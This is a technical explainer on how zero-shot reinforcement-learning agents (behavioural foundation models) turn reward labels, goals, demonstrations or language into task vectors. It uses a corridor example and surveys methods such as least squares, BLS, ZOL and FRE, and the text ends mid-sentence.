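# Telling a zero-shot agent what to do: reward samples, goal states, demonstrations and language

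## How an agent trained without a task is told what to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Usually, a designer writes down a reward for one task, and the agent practises until it collects a lot of reward. A new task means practising again from the start. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent first learns how its environment responds to its actions, without being given a task. A person states the task only when they want to use the agent, which must then act well without further training or planning.

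Such an agent is usually called a behavioural foundation model (BFM), because it holds many behaviours and a prompt selects one. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes a BFM for a simulated human body. The same fixed network follows recorded motions, adopts poses and maximises rewards. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid.

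The person using such an agent supplies only an instruction, which may be a set of states labelled with rewards, a single goal state, a recorded demonstration or a sentence. The instruction has to be converted into a short list of numbers, called the task vector, before the agent can act on it.

### A corridor with five cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered x = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2 from left to right. Its state, meaning its situation at a given moment, is the cell it occupies. Its actions are to move left, move right or stay, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A reward assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives the number for whichever state it arrives in. Here the reward is 1 for the right-hand end cell and 0 for the others.

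The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts in full on the first step, for 0.9 of its size on the second, for 0.81 on the third, and so on. The value of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards. An agent that starts in the middle cell, walks right and then stays put reaches the end on its second step and collects a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9.

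An action value, written Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In the middle cell, the action values under this policy are 9 for moving right, 8.1 for staying and 7.29 for moving left. A policy can be improved by switching, in each state, to the action with the highest action value. If a policy already takes the best action in every state according to its own action values, it is optimal.

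### What counts as zero-shot

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) gave the standard statement of the problem. During training, the agent sees only transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It must compute a compact summary of the environment from these transitions. When it is later given a reward function, it must turn the summary into a good policy using only elementary computations. Ideally, that policy performs about as well as one an ordinary algorithm would have learned from the same data with the rewards attached.

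Touati and colleagues point out that an easy solution, in principle, is to list every possible reward up to some precision and learn the best policy for each in advance. No computer could hold that list for an interesting environment, so a practical method has to exploit the overlap between tasks. For example, learning to get from a to c has much in common with learning to get from a to b and from b to c.

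The ban on planning separates zero-shot agents from those that rely on a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. Training a world model also requires no reward, but an agent that uses one has to search through simulated futures for each new task. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) explains that planning and fine-tuning both produce policies the trained agent did not already contain, whereas a zero-shot agent may only select from those it has. The strictest form of this requirement, called instant extraction, is that the computation needed to select a policy does not grow with the number stored. Some methods that the field accepts as zero-shot don't meet this condition because they still run a modest search.

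The name "zero-shot" slightly overstates what these agents do. Touati and colleagues describe the method as few-shot with zero planning when the task arrives as reward samples, and reserve "truly zero-shot" for a reward known as an explicit function. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects more strongly that zero-shot generalisation normally means succeeding at a new task on the first attempt with no prior data, which an agent that needs reward-labelled data to identify its task does not do. It also stresses that these agents adapt to new rewards in a fixed environment but fail when the environment itself changes. The corridor agent can therefore take on a new task in the same corridor, but it can't be expected to cope if a sixth cell is added.

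### Why value is linear in the reward

Zero-shot agents split value into a part that depends on behaviour and a part that depends on the task. The idea goes back to *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993), which proposed representing states by the states that tend to follow them. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to continuous environments and used it to transfer knowledge from one reward to another. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) then removed the need to supply the features in advance.

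The behaviour part is the successor measure: for a given policy and starting point, the discounted amount of time the agent will spend in each state. In the corridor, an agent that starts in the middle, moves right and keeps to the walk-right policy spends 1 unit of discounted time in cell 1 and 9 units in cell 2. It spends none anywhere else. (Touati and Ollivier started the count at the current state. Touati and colleagues start it at the next one, and the corridor figures follow them.) To get the action value for any reward, multiply the time in each state by the reward there and add up:

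Q(s, a) = sum over states s' of M(s, a, s') × r(s')

Here M is the successor measure and r is the reward. Calculating M requires no reward, so the same table of times can be used to evaluate the policy on every task. The formula is linear in the reward, so doubling the reward doubles the value, and adding two rewards adds their values.

This holds for a fixed policy but not for the best achievable value, because the best policy changes with the reward. If both ends of the corridor are worth 1, the best value from the middle is still 9, not 18, since the agent can only go one way. Touati and Ollivier make the same point about an agent that must reach the nearer of two equally good targets. The hard part of the zero-shot problem is therefore having the right policy ready, because evaluating a known policy on a new reward is easy.

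A table with an entry for every state is out of the question for a walking robot. Successor features shrink it. Describe each state by a few numbers, its state features φ(s), and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)·z, where z is the list of weights and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding. Then

Q(s, a) = expected sum of [φ(s₁)·z + γ φ(s₂)·z + γ² φ(s₃)·z + ...]

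with s₁, s₂, s₃ the states that the policy visits in turn. The weights z are the same in every term, so they come out of the sum:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·z

where ψ, the successor features, is the expected discounted total of each feature along the way. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a maker of several goods whose production line is stable while prices move. The expected output is ψ, the prices are z, and a change of prices requires no new forecast of output. They also note that the assumption about the reward costs nothing when the reward is known beforehand, since the reward itself can serve as a feature. It becomes a real restriction when the features are fixed first and the task comes later. The set of rewards that the features can express exactly is their span.

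In the corridor, let the features be φ(x) = (1, x/√2), so the first is the same in every cell and the second grows from left to right. For the agent that moves right from the middle, ψ is about (10, 13.4).

### What the forward and backward maps do

Barreto and colleagues kept a library of policies, each learned for its own task, and scored all of them on the new reward. A later refinement, universal successor features, labels each policy with the reward weights for which it is optimal. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that once the weights of the new task are known, they identify the policy directly, so there is no need to score every policy. The features must still come from somewhere, and the forward-backward (FB) agent of Touati and Ollivier learns them together with the rest of the agent.

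It consists of two maps and a family of policies. The forward map F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and returns a list of numbers summarising where the behaviour for z leads from there. The backward map B takes a state and returns an equally long list that encodes the state as a destination. Training pushes the product of the two towards the successor measure:

M(s, a, s') ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s') × ρ(s')

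where ρ(s') is the share of the training data that state s' makes up.

In outline, the algorithm starts each round of training by drawing a new random z, a recorded transition and an unrelated state s'. It then checks whether the discounted time at s', counted from the start of the transition, equals γ times the discounted time at s' counted from the end, plus 1 if the transition ends in s'. The algorithm adjusts F and B to reduce any mismatch. It also adjusts the policy for z, so that in each state the policy is more likely to choose the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z. Nobody supplies a task, but Di Ventura and colleagues call the procedure "pseudo reward-free" because each random z stands for a random reward that the agent practises on.

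To see why the policy maximises that particular product, put the factorised M into the formula for value. F does not depend on s' and comes out of the sum, which leaves

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·z, with z = the average of r(s) B(s) over the training data.

So this average turns a reward into a vector z, and F·z is the action value, under that reward, of the policy for z. That policy is defined to take the action with the largest F·z. It therefore always takes the best action according to its own action values, which makes it optimal for that reward. Touati and Ollivier prove that this holds for every bounded reward if the factorisation is exact.

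The vector z both describes the task, as the weights in the value formula, and determines the agent's behaviour, as an input to the policy network. The network no longer changes after training, so each z gives one policy, though several vectors may give the same one. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour, so Tirinzoni and colleagues can rescale z to a standard length without harm.

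Exact factorisation is not achievable in practice. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that, when B encodes states together with actions, it requires lists at least as long as the number of state-action pairs, which is fifteen for the corridor and infinite for a continuous environment. With shorter lists, the predicted values are always badly wrong for some rewards. They also point out that training is circular, because F and B depend on the policies, which in turn depend on F, so it is unclear whether training converges. Their variant avoids this circularity by learning F and B for one fixed policy, and it improved zero-shot performance by an average of 24% across ten simulated domains.

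Even so, an FB agent can perform well with short vectors. Touati and colleagues tested one on 13 tasks in four simulated environments, using vectors of 50 numbers (100 in a maze) and three sets of exploration data. Averaged across all tasks and datasets, it reached 81% of the score of an ordinary algorithm trained on the same data with each task's rewards included. The best of the ten ways of choosing successor features that they compared with it reached 74%.

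### Every instruction ends as a vector

The agent's policy takes two inputs, the current state and a vector z, so a person can tell the agent what to do only through z. Two instructions that produce the same z produce the same behaviour, even if they differ in wording or intent. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, treat this step, task inference, as a problem in its own right, because a poor vector can make the agent follow a poor policy even when it has learned a better one.

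For an FB agent, Tirinzoni and colleagues use the backward map B to convert three kinds of task specification into a task vector. Reward-labelled states become the average of r(s) B(s) over the samples. A goal state s becomes B(s), and the first formula gives the same vector, up to scale, when only s has a nonzero reward. A demonstration becomes the average of B over its states.

An instruction in words needs an extra step because B encodes states, not words. One method is to have a language model write reward code, a short program that computes a reward from the state, and then treat the result like any other reward. *InterEvolve* (2026) does this and revises the program based on how a fixed humanoid controller behaves when given that reward. The other method, used in *RLZero* (2024), is to have a video model generate a demonstration from the instruction for the agent to imitate. Some agents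 accept a much narrower range of instructions. A goal-conditioned agent, for example, is trained to reach a single state given as input. It takes that state in place of z, so it can't be given a reward spread over many states.

The corridor shows the first conversion in full. Its two features suit the arithmetic: if all five cells are equally common in the data, each feature has an average square of 1, and the product of the two averages 0. In technical terms their second-moment matrix is the identity. The regression that normally fits a reward to the features then reduces to the simple average of reward times features, and φ can serve as B. With a reward of 1 in cell 2, only that cell contributes:

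z = (1/5) × (1, 2/√2) ≈ (0.2, 0.283)

Multiplying z back into the features gives the reward that the vector actually represents.

| Cell x | -2 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward represented by z | -0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The second row is a straight line because a constant and a slope can only combine into one. Under this reward, the estimated action value ψ·z of moving right from the middle is 5.8, against 5.42 for staying one step and 4.88 for starting with a step left. The true values are 9, 8.1 and 7.29. All three estimates are too low, but they are in the right order, so the agent walks to the right-hand end and stays there, as the person asked. Naming cell 2 as a goal instead gives z = (1, 1.414), which is five times the earlier vector and produces the same walk.

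### Three kinds of error

The flawed translation did no harm in this example, but such flaws can cause problems with other instructions or agents. When an agent behaves wrongly, it helps to know where the error arose.

Statement error is the difference between what the person wants and the literal content of the instruction. If the person wanted the agent in cell 1, beside the end cell, but put the reward in cell 2 by mistake, nothing later can reveal the mistake. Encoding error is the difference between that literal content and what the task vector represents. In the corridor, this is the difference between the two rows of the table. Agent error is how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best behaviour for the task vector it received. A badly trained corridor agent might receive the vector (0.2, 0.283), walk right and stop one cell early.

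Tu and colleagues observe that a policy performs as well as the optimal one if it visits the same states, even when the reconstructed reward is incorrect. The ramp is an example of this.

An agent's behaviour often does not show whether a failure comes from the encoding of the task or from the agent itself. In a grid maze, Touati and Ollivier saw an FB agent with 25-number vectors often stop right next to its goal, and attributed this to the blurring that short vectors cause. Short vectors blur both the encoding of the goal and the forecasts that the policy relies on, so either could be responsible. Experiments can sometimes separate the two. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) added noise to the observations of an FB agent controlling a simulated walker. When the noise went only into B, the agent misidentified the task, which is an encoding fault. When it went only into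 F and the policy, the agent misidentified its own state, which is a fault of the agent.

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the total error differently, into inference, reward and approximation error. Their reward error corresponds roughly to encoding error, and the other two fall mostly under agent error. Their scheme has no counterpart to statement error, because they assume the given reward function is the one the person wanted.

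## Reward-labelled states and the regression that fits a task vector

A list of states with a reward for each is the most general instruction a zero-shot agent accepts, because the rewards can make any state preferable to any other by any amount. For example, to get a simulated robot to run, a user can take a few thousand recorded states and label each with the robot's forward speed. The agent then uses linear regression to find a task vector z whose represented reward, φ(s)·z, is as close as possible to the listed rewards. For most zero-shot agents, task inference consists entirely of this regression.

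### Two formulas for one fit

"As close as possible" normally means least squares: z minimises the average of (r(s) − φ(s)·z)² over the labelled states. At the minimum, nudging any one weight leaves this average unchanged to first order, which gives one equation per feature. With E for the average over the labelled states, the equations together are

E[φ(s) (r(s) − φ(s)·z)] = 0

and solving them for z gives

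z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

The vector E[φr] contains the average product of the reward and each feature. The second-moment matrix E[φφᵀ] contains the average product of each pair of features, and multiplying E[φr] by the inverse of this matrix corrects for differences in scale and overlap between features. If the reward is a linear combination of the features, the regression recovers its weights exactly, and a perfectly trained agent then acts optimally.

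An FB agent uses z = E[B(s) r(s)], with no matrix to invert. Touati and colleagues show how this fits with the regression. The forward map F gives successor features for φ = E[BBᵀ]⁻¹B, which is a rescaled and untangled version of B. The second-moment matrix of these features is E[BBᵀ]⁻¹, so the regression formula becomes

z = E[BBᵀ] · E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ E[Br] = E[Br]

and the matrices cancel. The FB average is therefore a least-squares fit as well. When E[BBᵀ] is the identity matrix, as in the corridor, φ and B coincide. FB training encourages this with an added penalty. It also follows that an FB agent with d numbers in its vector is exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards, as any agent built on successor features is. The guarantee for every reward applies only to an exact factorisation.

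The cancellation only works if each state is as common among the labels as it was in the training data. Suppose the corridor's reward is 3 − x, which falls from left to right, and the person labels only cells 0, 1 and 2, with rewards 3, 2 and 1. The regression gives z = (3, -1.41), which represents the true reward, and the agent walks left. The simple average gives z = (2, 0.94), which represents a reward that rises to the right, so the agent walks the wrong way. The average fails, even though every label is correct, because the labels cover only the right half of the corridor.

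### How many labels, and from where

Touati and colleagues specified each task with 10,000 reward-labelled states, except in the maze, where they gave the goal directly. Tu and colleagues also used 10,000 for most tasks, but 50,000 for a simulated humanoid. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) took an average over 100,000 labelled states for the same humanoid.

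Researchers draw states from stored experience, usually the recordings on which the agent trained, and a program computes the reward of each one. Labelling then takes little effort, and the sampled states roughly match the training data, as the FB average requires. Labels are harder to get when rewards come only from acting in the environment. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a method for this case that keeps the number of reward evaluations small.

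Random errors in the labels matter little at these sample sizes. Suppose each label carries independent noise of standard deviation σ. Each fitted weight then adds about σ²/N to the average squared error of the represented reward, where N is the number of labels. With d weights, the typical error is

σ √(d/N)

For d = 50, N = 10,000 and σ = 1, this is 0.07. With only 100 labels, it would be 0.71, about 70% of the noise in a single label.

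More labels don't help fit the part of a reward that lies outside the span of the features, and some training methods leave that span smaller than the length of the feature vector suggests. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained features by having a network predict the features of the next state. During training, the features of different states grew more alike, and features that are nearly the same across states can't express rewards that differ between them. A penalty that pushed the second-moment matrix towards the identity kept the features diverse. With this penalty, the simple training method matched or beat more elaborate ones.

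### A reward that the features cannot represent

If the corridor's reward moves one cell to the left, so that cell 1 is worth 1 and every other cell 0, the regression with features φ(x) = (1, x/√2) gives z = (0.2, 0.141). The represented reward again increases linearly from left to right, so the agent walks through cell 1 to the end of the corridor and stays there. Starting from the middle, it collects the reward once, for a discounted total of 1, whereas stopping in cell 1 would have earned 10.

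No straight line peaks at cell 1, so no task vector could have made this agent stop there. Adding a third feature, x² − 2, lets the represented reward be a curve.

| Cell x | -2 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fit with two features | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fit with three features | -0.14 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The average squared error falls only from 0.14 to 0.126. The new fit is still poor, with a reward of 0.34 in the middle cell where the instruction has 0. But cell 1 now ranks highest, so the agent goes there and stays, and its behaviour is perfect.

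The third feature also shows what the second-moment matrix is for. Its average square is 2.8, while the other two features have an average square of 1, so the regression divides by 2.8 and gives the feature a weight of -0.071. The simple average of reward times feature would give it a weight of -0.2. With that weight, the represented reward would peak in the middle cell, and an agent built on these successor features would stop one cell short.

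Even with enough features, the ranking can be wrong, because the fit depends on which states are on the list. Suppose the list has ten states: three in cell -2, three in cell -1, two in cell 0 and one in each of cells 1 and 2. The same three features now give fitted rewards of -0.06, 0.08, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.31. Most of the labels are on the left, so the regression mainly reduces the error there, and the fitted reward keeps rising through cell 2. The agent therefore overshoots cell 1 again. This time it already has a policy that stops in cell 1, and the vector fitted to evenly spread labels would select it, but the regression on this list produces a different vector.

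### Beyond least squares

Tu and colleagues addressed this problem in October 2026 with a method called BLS ("Beyond Least Squares"), which changes the task vector but not the trained agent.

They start from a bound on how much value an imperfect fit can lose. Let r be the reward in the instruction and r̂ the fitted one. Let Δr = r̂ − r be the fitting error. Let ΔM be the discounted time that the best policy for r̂ spends in each state, minus the time that the best policy for r spends there. The value lost by following the policy for r̂ is then the sum of −ΔM × r over all states. Writing r as r̂ − Δr splits this into two sums. The sum of −ΔM × r̂ can't be positive, because no policy does better on r̂ than the one that is best for it. Dropping it leaves the sum of ΔM × Δr, which gives

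value lost ≤ (total of |ΔM| over all states) × (largest |Δr|)

where the total is the one for the worst starting state. In the corridor with two features, the largest fitting error is 0.7 and the total is 20, so the bound is 14. The actual loss from the middle cell is 9. With three features and evenly spread labels, the fitting error still reaches 0.63, but both policies visit the same states. The total is 0, and so is the loss.

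The bound is zero if either factor is zero, but least squares reduces only the fitting error. The bound also assumes that the agent follows the best policy for r̂, so it covers encoding error but not agent error.

Minimising ΔM directly would require knowing the best policy in advance, so Tu and colleagues rely on a rule of thumb. Good policies spend most of their time in high-reward states, and rewards that rank states in the same order tend to produce similar behaviour. They present this as an empirical observation, and exceptions are easy to construct. For example, if cell 2 has a reward of 1 and cell -1 has a reward of 0.5, an agent in cell -1 should walk to cell 2, which earns 8.1 against 5 for staying. If the reward in cell -1 rises to 0.9, the ranking is unchanged, but staying now earns 9 and is the better choice.

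The procedure begins with the least-squares vector. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N. When only the goal earns the full reward, G holds the states that attain the maximum; when rewards vary smoothly, it holds the top 5%. Gradient descent then adjusts z to reduce a soft-margin loss:

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z)

Because of the exponentials, the lowest fitted rewards in G dominate the first term and the highest fitted rewards in N dominate the second. Reducing the loss therefore raises the fitted rewards of good states where they are too low and lowers those of poor states where they are too high. A simpler loss would compare only the lowest fitted reward in G with the highest in N, but it would ignore all other misplaced states and would not be smooth enough for gradient descent to work well.

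On its own, this loss could move the vector far from one that fits the labels. Tu and colleagues therefore add a trust-region penalty, which is λ times the average squared difference between the new fitted rewards and the least-squares ones. Least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so this average equals the squared error that the new vector adds. λ thus sets how much accuracy the method may give up for a better ranking. The adjustment runs for 500 steps, with z rescaled to length 1 after each, and takes less than 1.5 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

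The ten-state list for the corridor shows the effect. G contains the labelled state in cell 1, and N contains the other nine. The last row of the table gives the fit after one gradient descent step of size 0.2 on the soft-margin loss. As in BLS, the loss is calculated on fitted rewards divided by their standard deviation.

| Cell x | -2 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labelled states | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
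| Reward in the instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Least-squares fit | -0.06 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Fit after one soft-margin step | -0.13 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The average squared error over the ten states goes up slightly, from 0.074 to 0.076. The discounted reward the agent collects from the middle goes up from 1 to 10.

### What BLS gains in experiments

Tu and colleagues tested BLS mainly on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses mazes or a robot arm handles objects, and reward depends on reaching a goal. They compared five ways of learning state features. Laplacian features are similar for states that follow one another. ICVF learns features that predict outcomes under many possible intentions. HILP learns features whose distances approximate travel times between states. FB learns features through the backward map, and TD-JEPA learns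 features that predict later features. The table gives average success rates (%) over nine task families, first for agents that receive measurements such as joint positions and then for agents that receive images.

| State features | Least squares | BLS | Least squares, images | BLS, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
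| FB | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

All ten averages rise, though the gain for ICVF with images is negligible. With HILP features, BLS makes the agent about as good as one trained specifically to reach goals. Across the five kinds of features, BLS also beats two methods that search for a better vector by acting in the environment. Its effect varies widely between tasks. For TD-JEPA, success at moving a single cube rises from 20.3% to 55.9%, which accounts for nearly a third of its overall gain. For FB, success in one of the large mazes falls from 51.5% to 45.7%. The results come from three training runs per agent, and the researchers chose λ separately for each kind of feature and observation, with values from 0.3 to 20. Anyone with a new agent would also have to choose λ.

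Tu and colleagues provided the clearest evidence that the regression itself was at fault by varying the length of the task vector. They trained HILP agents with 25 to 1,000 features on a medium-sized maze and kept the number of labels fixed.

| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with least squares (%) | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
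| Success with BLS (%) | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

With least squares, lengthening the vector beyond 50 features hurt performance, even though longer vectors can represent more rewards. The results for BLS rule out worse learned behaviour in the larger agents as the cause. Given a suitable vector, an agent with 500 features reached the goal in about 80% of attempts, so it had the right policies and least squares failed to select them. Label noise is an unlikely cause, because a program computed the labels. But a sparse reward that the features fit badly may have a similar effect, because the leftover error varies from sample to sample much as noise does, and it can disturb ten times as many weights at 500 features as at 50.

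Gains are smaller when the reward is dense, meaning that it varies across many states instead of marking out a goal. On 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with scores averaged over four kinds of features, BLS raised the mean score from 563 to 619 and improved the score on 18 tasks. About three quarters of that increase came from the eight tasks in which a point moves around a plane, while the scores for a two-legged walker hardly changed. This fits the corridor example, because labels that vary smoothly across many states already constrain the ranking fairly well. Tu and colleagues likewise found that a large λ, which keeps the vector near the least-squares fit, works better for dense rewards, and that a small λ works better for sparse ones.

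The humanoid results need some care, because plain least squares was never the standard method there. Tirinzoni and colleagues weight each labelled state by e^(10r) before averaging, so a state with reward 1 counts 148 times as much as one with reward 0.5, on top of the difference in reward. On 45 humanoid tasks and five separately trained agents, Tu and colleagues measured these average scores as a fraction of an expert's:

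- 0.496 for plain least squares
- 0.613 for the exponential weighting
- 0.648 for BLS started from the least-squares vector
- 0.700 for BLS started from the weighted vector

The improvement over existing practice is therefore from 0.613 to 0.700. The weighting is itself a simple way to prioritise the best states, but it works only with graded rewards. When every reward is 0 or 1, all the states that contribute to the average have the same weight, so the weighting doesn't change the vector's direction.

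### Reweighting the labels by where the agent will go

Least squares gives every labelled state the same weight, so the states that appear most often in the recordings dominate the fit, even if a good policy would rarely visit them. Asadulaev and colleagues illustrate this with a ring-shaped world whose recorded states thin out towards the rim. They set rewards in the shape of a square, two circles and a cross. The usual FB average produced blurred versions of these shapes, although the same features could represent them much more sharply with a different vector.

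Their method, Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning (ZOL), searches for a better vector by estimating how much reward each candidate would collect. It needs no new experience, because an FB agent already contains a forecast of where each policy goes. Dividing the factorised successor measure by ρ, the share of each state in the training data, gives the weight

w(s) = (1 − γ) F·B(s)

where F is the forward map for the candidate z, averaged over starting states. The factor 1 − γ turns discounted times into shares of the total. A weight of 3 means that the policy would spend three times as large a share of its time in s as the recordings do. The estimated reward is then

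E[w(s) (r(s) − r̄)]

with r̄ the average reward. In other words, each label counts in proportion to the time the policy would spend in that state. ZOL changes z in small steps to increase this estimate, usually 100 to 200 of them. A penalty on the average of (w − 1)² discourages policies that stray far from the recorded states, and another penalty keeps z close to the vector from which the search started. Subtracting r̄ stops a constant bonus, such as a reward for staying upright, from drawing the search towards doing nothing.

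A short calculation shows a limit on what this search can add. If r̄ is left out, substituting the formula for w into the estimate gives (1 − γ) F·E[Br], in which the labels appear only through E[Br], the vector that an FB agent would have used anyway. If F and B were exact, that vector would also be the best candidate. ZOL can therefore improve on it only by making up for errors in F and B, or through its stabilising steps, which keep all weights positive, rescale them to average 1 and cap the largest. Asadulaev and colleagues prove another limit: if the recorded states already match those that the policy visits, every weight is 1 and there is nothing to gain.

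In the researchers' own tests, ZOL raised an FB agent's average score on 16 control tasks from 592.5 to 627.2, and its average success rate on OGBench tasks from 0.45 to 0.47. The paper lists the best settings separately for each control task. When the researchers instead varied the settings across all tasks together, the averages for the different values stayed between 594 and 596, barely above the plain FB score. Part of the control gain thus appears to depend on tuning for each task, which requires trying the agent on the task first.

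Tu and colleagues ran ZOL on their FB agents for OGBench and found no improvement on average, with 40.2% success against 40.8% for least squares. Results on individual tasks changed much more. Success rose from 7.6% to 33.5% on a manipulation task with several objects, far more than BLS achieved there, but fell by between 11 and 18 percentage points in three of the mazes. Starting BLS from the ZOL vector gave 44.3%, about the same as the 44.8% from starting it at the least-squares vector. ZOL and BLS seem to correct different errors, but neither group offers a way to tell in advance which method a new task needs.

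### A network that reads the labels

BLS and ZOL change how the agent chooses z, but the features still limit which rewards z can represent. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) replaces the regression with functional reward encoding (FRE), in which a neural network reads a small set of states and rewards and outputs the task vector.

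Training starts with an encoder and a decoder. The researchers generate a random reward function and use it to label a sample of recorded states with rewards. The encoder, a transformer that treats its inputs as an unordered set, turns these state-reward pairs into a vector. The decoder takes the vector and a state from a different sample, and predicts that state's reward. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, with a penalty on how much information the vector carries. The vector has to capture the reward function as a whole, because storing only the particular pairs would not help the decoder with new states.

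Once the encoder has converged, the researchers freeze it and train a policy on further random rewards, giving the policy each reward's encoded vector as an input. At test time, the encoder converts 32 reward-labelled states into a vector, and the policy acts on that vector. The decoder need not be linear, so FRE has no span in the usual sense. In the corridor, an encoder trained on rewards for single cells could give the reward "only cell 1" its own vector, even if that vector had just two numbers.

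The reward functions used in training take the place of the span. Frans and colleagues mixed three kinds in equal parts: rewards for reaching one random state, random linear functions of the state, and small neural networks with random weights. Agents trained on all three had a higher total score than agents trained on any subset. Completely random functions would not work, because they have no structure that a short vector could summarise.

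With 32 labels, FRE averaged 57 out of 100 over mazes, simulated bodies and a kitchen scene. The FB agent averaged 24 and an agent with ordinary successor features 18, although each received 5,120 labels. The gap was widest in the kitchen, at 66 against 3 and 1. It reversed on tasks that reward a walker or a simulated cheetah for its speed:

| Task | FRE | FB | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
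| Reaching goals in a large maze | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Moving in a given direction in the maze | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Kitchen tasks | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Walker at a given velocity | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah at a given velocity | 20 | 51 | 25 |

These differences can't all be due to how the agents use their labels. Frans and colleagues trained the FRE policy with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one used for the FB and successor-feature agents, which ran on separate code. The FB agent also looks unusually weak. It never reached a goal in a large maze, while the FB agents of Tu and colleagues, with different recordings and plain least squares, succeeded in 52.4% of attempts in a large OGBench maze. The comparison by Frans and colleagues shows that a learned encoder can work with few labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the regression.

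FRE also gives up the guarantee that least squares returns the right weights for any reward inside the span. Its encoder isn't guaranteed to handle a reward unlike those in its training mixture, and Frans and colleagues describe their choice of mixture as somewhat ad hoc. People who know roughly what tasks they will give the agent can adjust the mixture before training, for example by adding random functions of position or velocity.

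## Getting by with few reward labels

Most methods in the previous section need thousands of labelled states, which are easy to get when a program computes the rewards. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, by Thomas Rupf and three colleagues, gives reasons why labels may be harder to get in practice. The developer of an agent may keep its training data private, leaving users with no recorded states to label. A person may have to judge each state, and at five seconds per judgement, 10,000 labels would take about 14 hours. If the agent sees through a camera, one image may not show whether it has succeeded. For example, a single frame of a robot holding a door handle doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing.

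Some rewards appear only after the agent has acted. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) give a user's direct feedback and the price of electricity as examples in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*.

The two main ways around the problem are letting the agent collect labels while it attempts the task and asking a person to compare recorded behaviours instead of scoring states.

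### Choosing a task vector while acting

Touati and Ollivier suggested that an agent facing an unknown reward should first explore and then fit z to the rewards it found. Bagot and colleagues object that the only exploration policy usually available is random movement, which may take a very long time to reach the relevant states. Random movement also wastes effort on differences that the agent can't use. For example, an agent whose state features describe position but not speed gains nothing from trying different speeds.

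In OpTI-BFM, a method by Rupf and colleagues, the agent explores with the behaviours it already has. At every step, it picks a task vector, takes one action from the corresponding policy, observes one reward and updates only its estimate of z.

The estimate comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared length of z. After some number of labels, it is

ẑ = V⁻¹ × (sum of φ(s) r(s)), with V = λI + (sum of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ)

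where the sums run over the states visited so far and I is the identity matrix. The penalty makes the formula usable even before the first label, when ẑ is zero. Each new label adds one term to each sum, so the agent never has to refit from scratch.

The matrix V also records how much the agent has learned about each combination of features. Bagot and colleagues, who developed a similar method independently, give a simple case: if each feature marks one region of a map, V just counts the visits to each region. OpTI-BFM uses V to draw a confidence ellipsoid around ẑ, which contains every vector w with

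(w − ẑ)ᵀ V (w − ẑ) ≤ β²

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the agent has explored well and wide in the others. The number β sets its overall size. With a suitable β, the ellipsoid contains the true task vector with high probability.

The agent then chooses optimistically. For each candidate z, it calculates how much reward the policy for z would collect if the true reward were the most favourable one in the ellipsoid. This comes to

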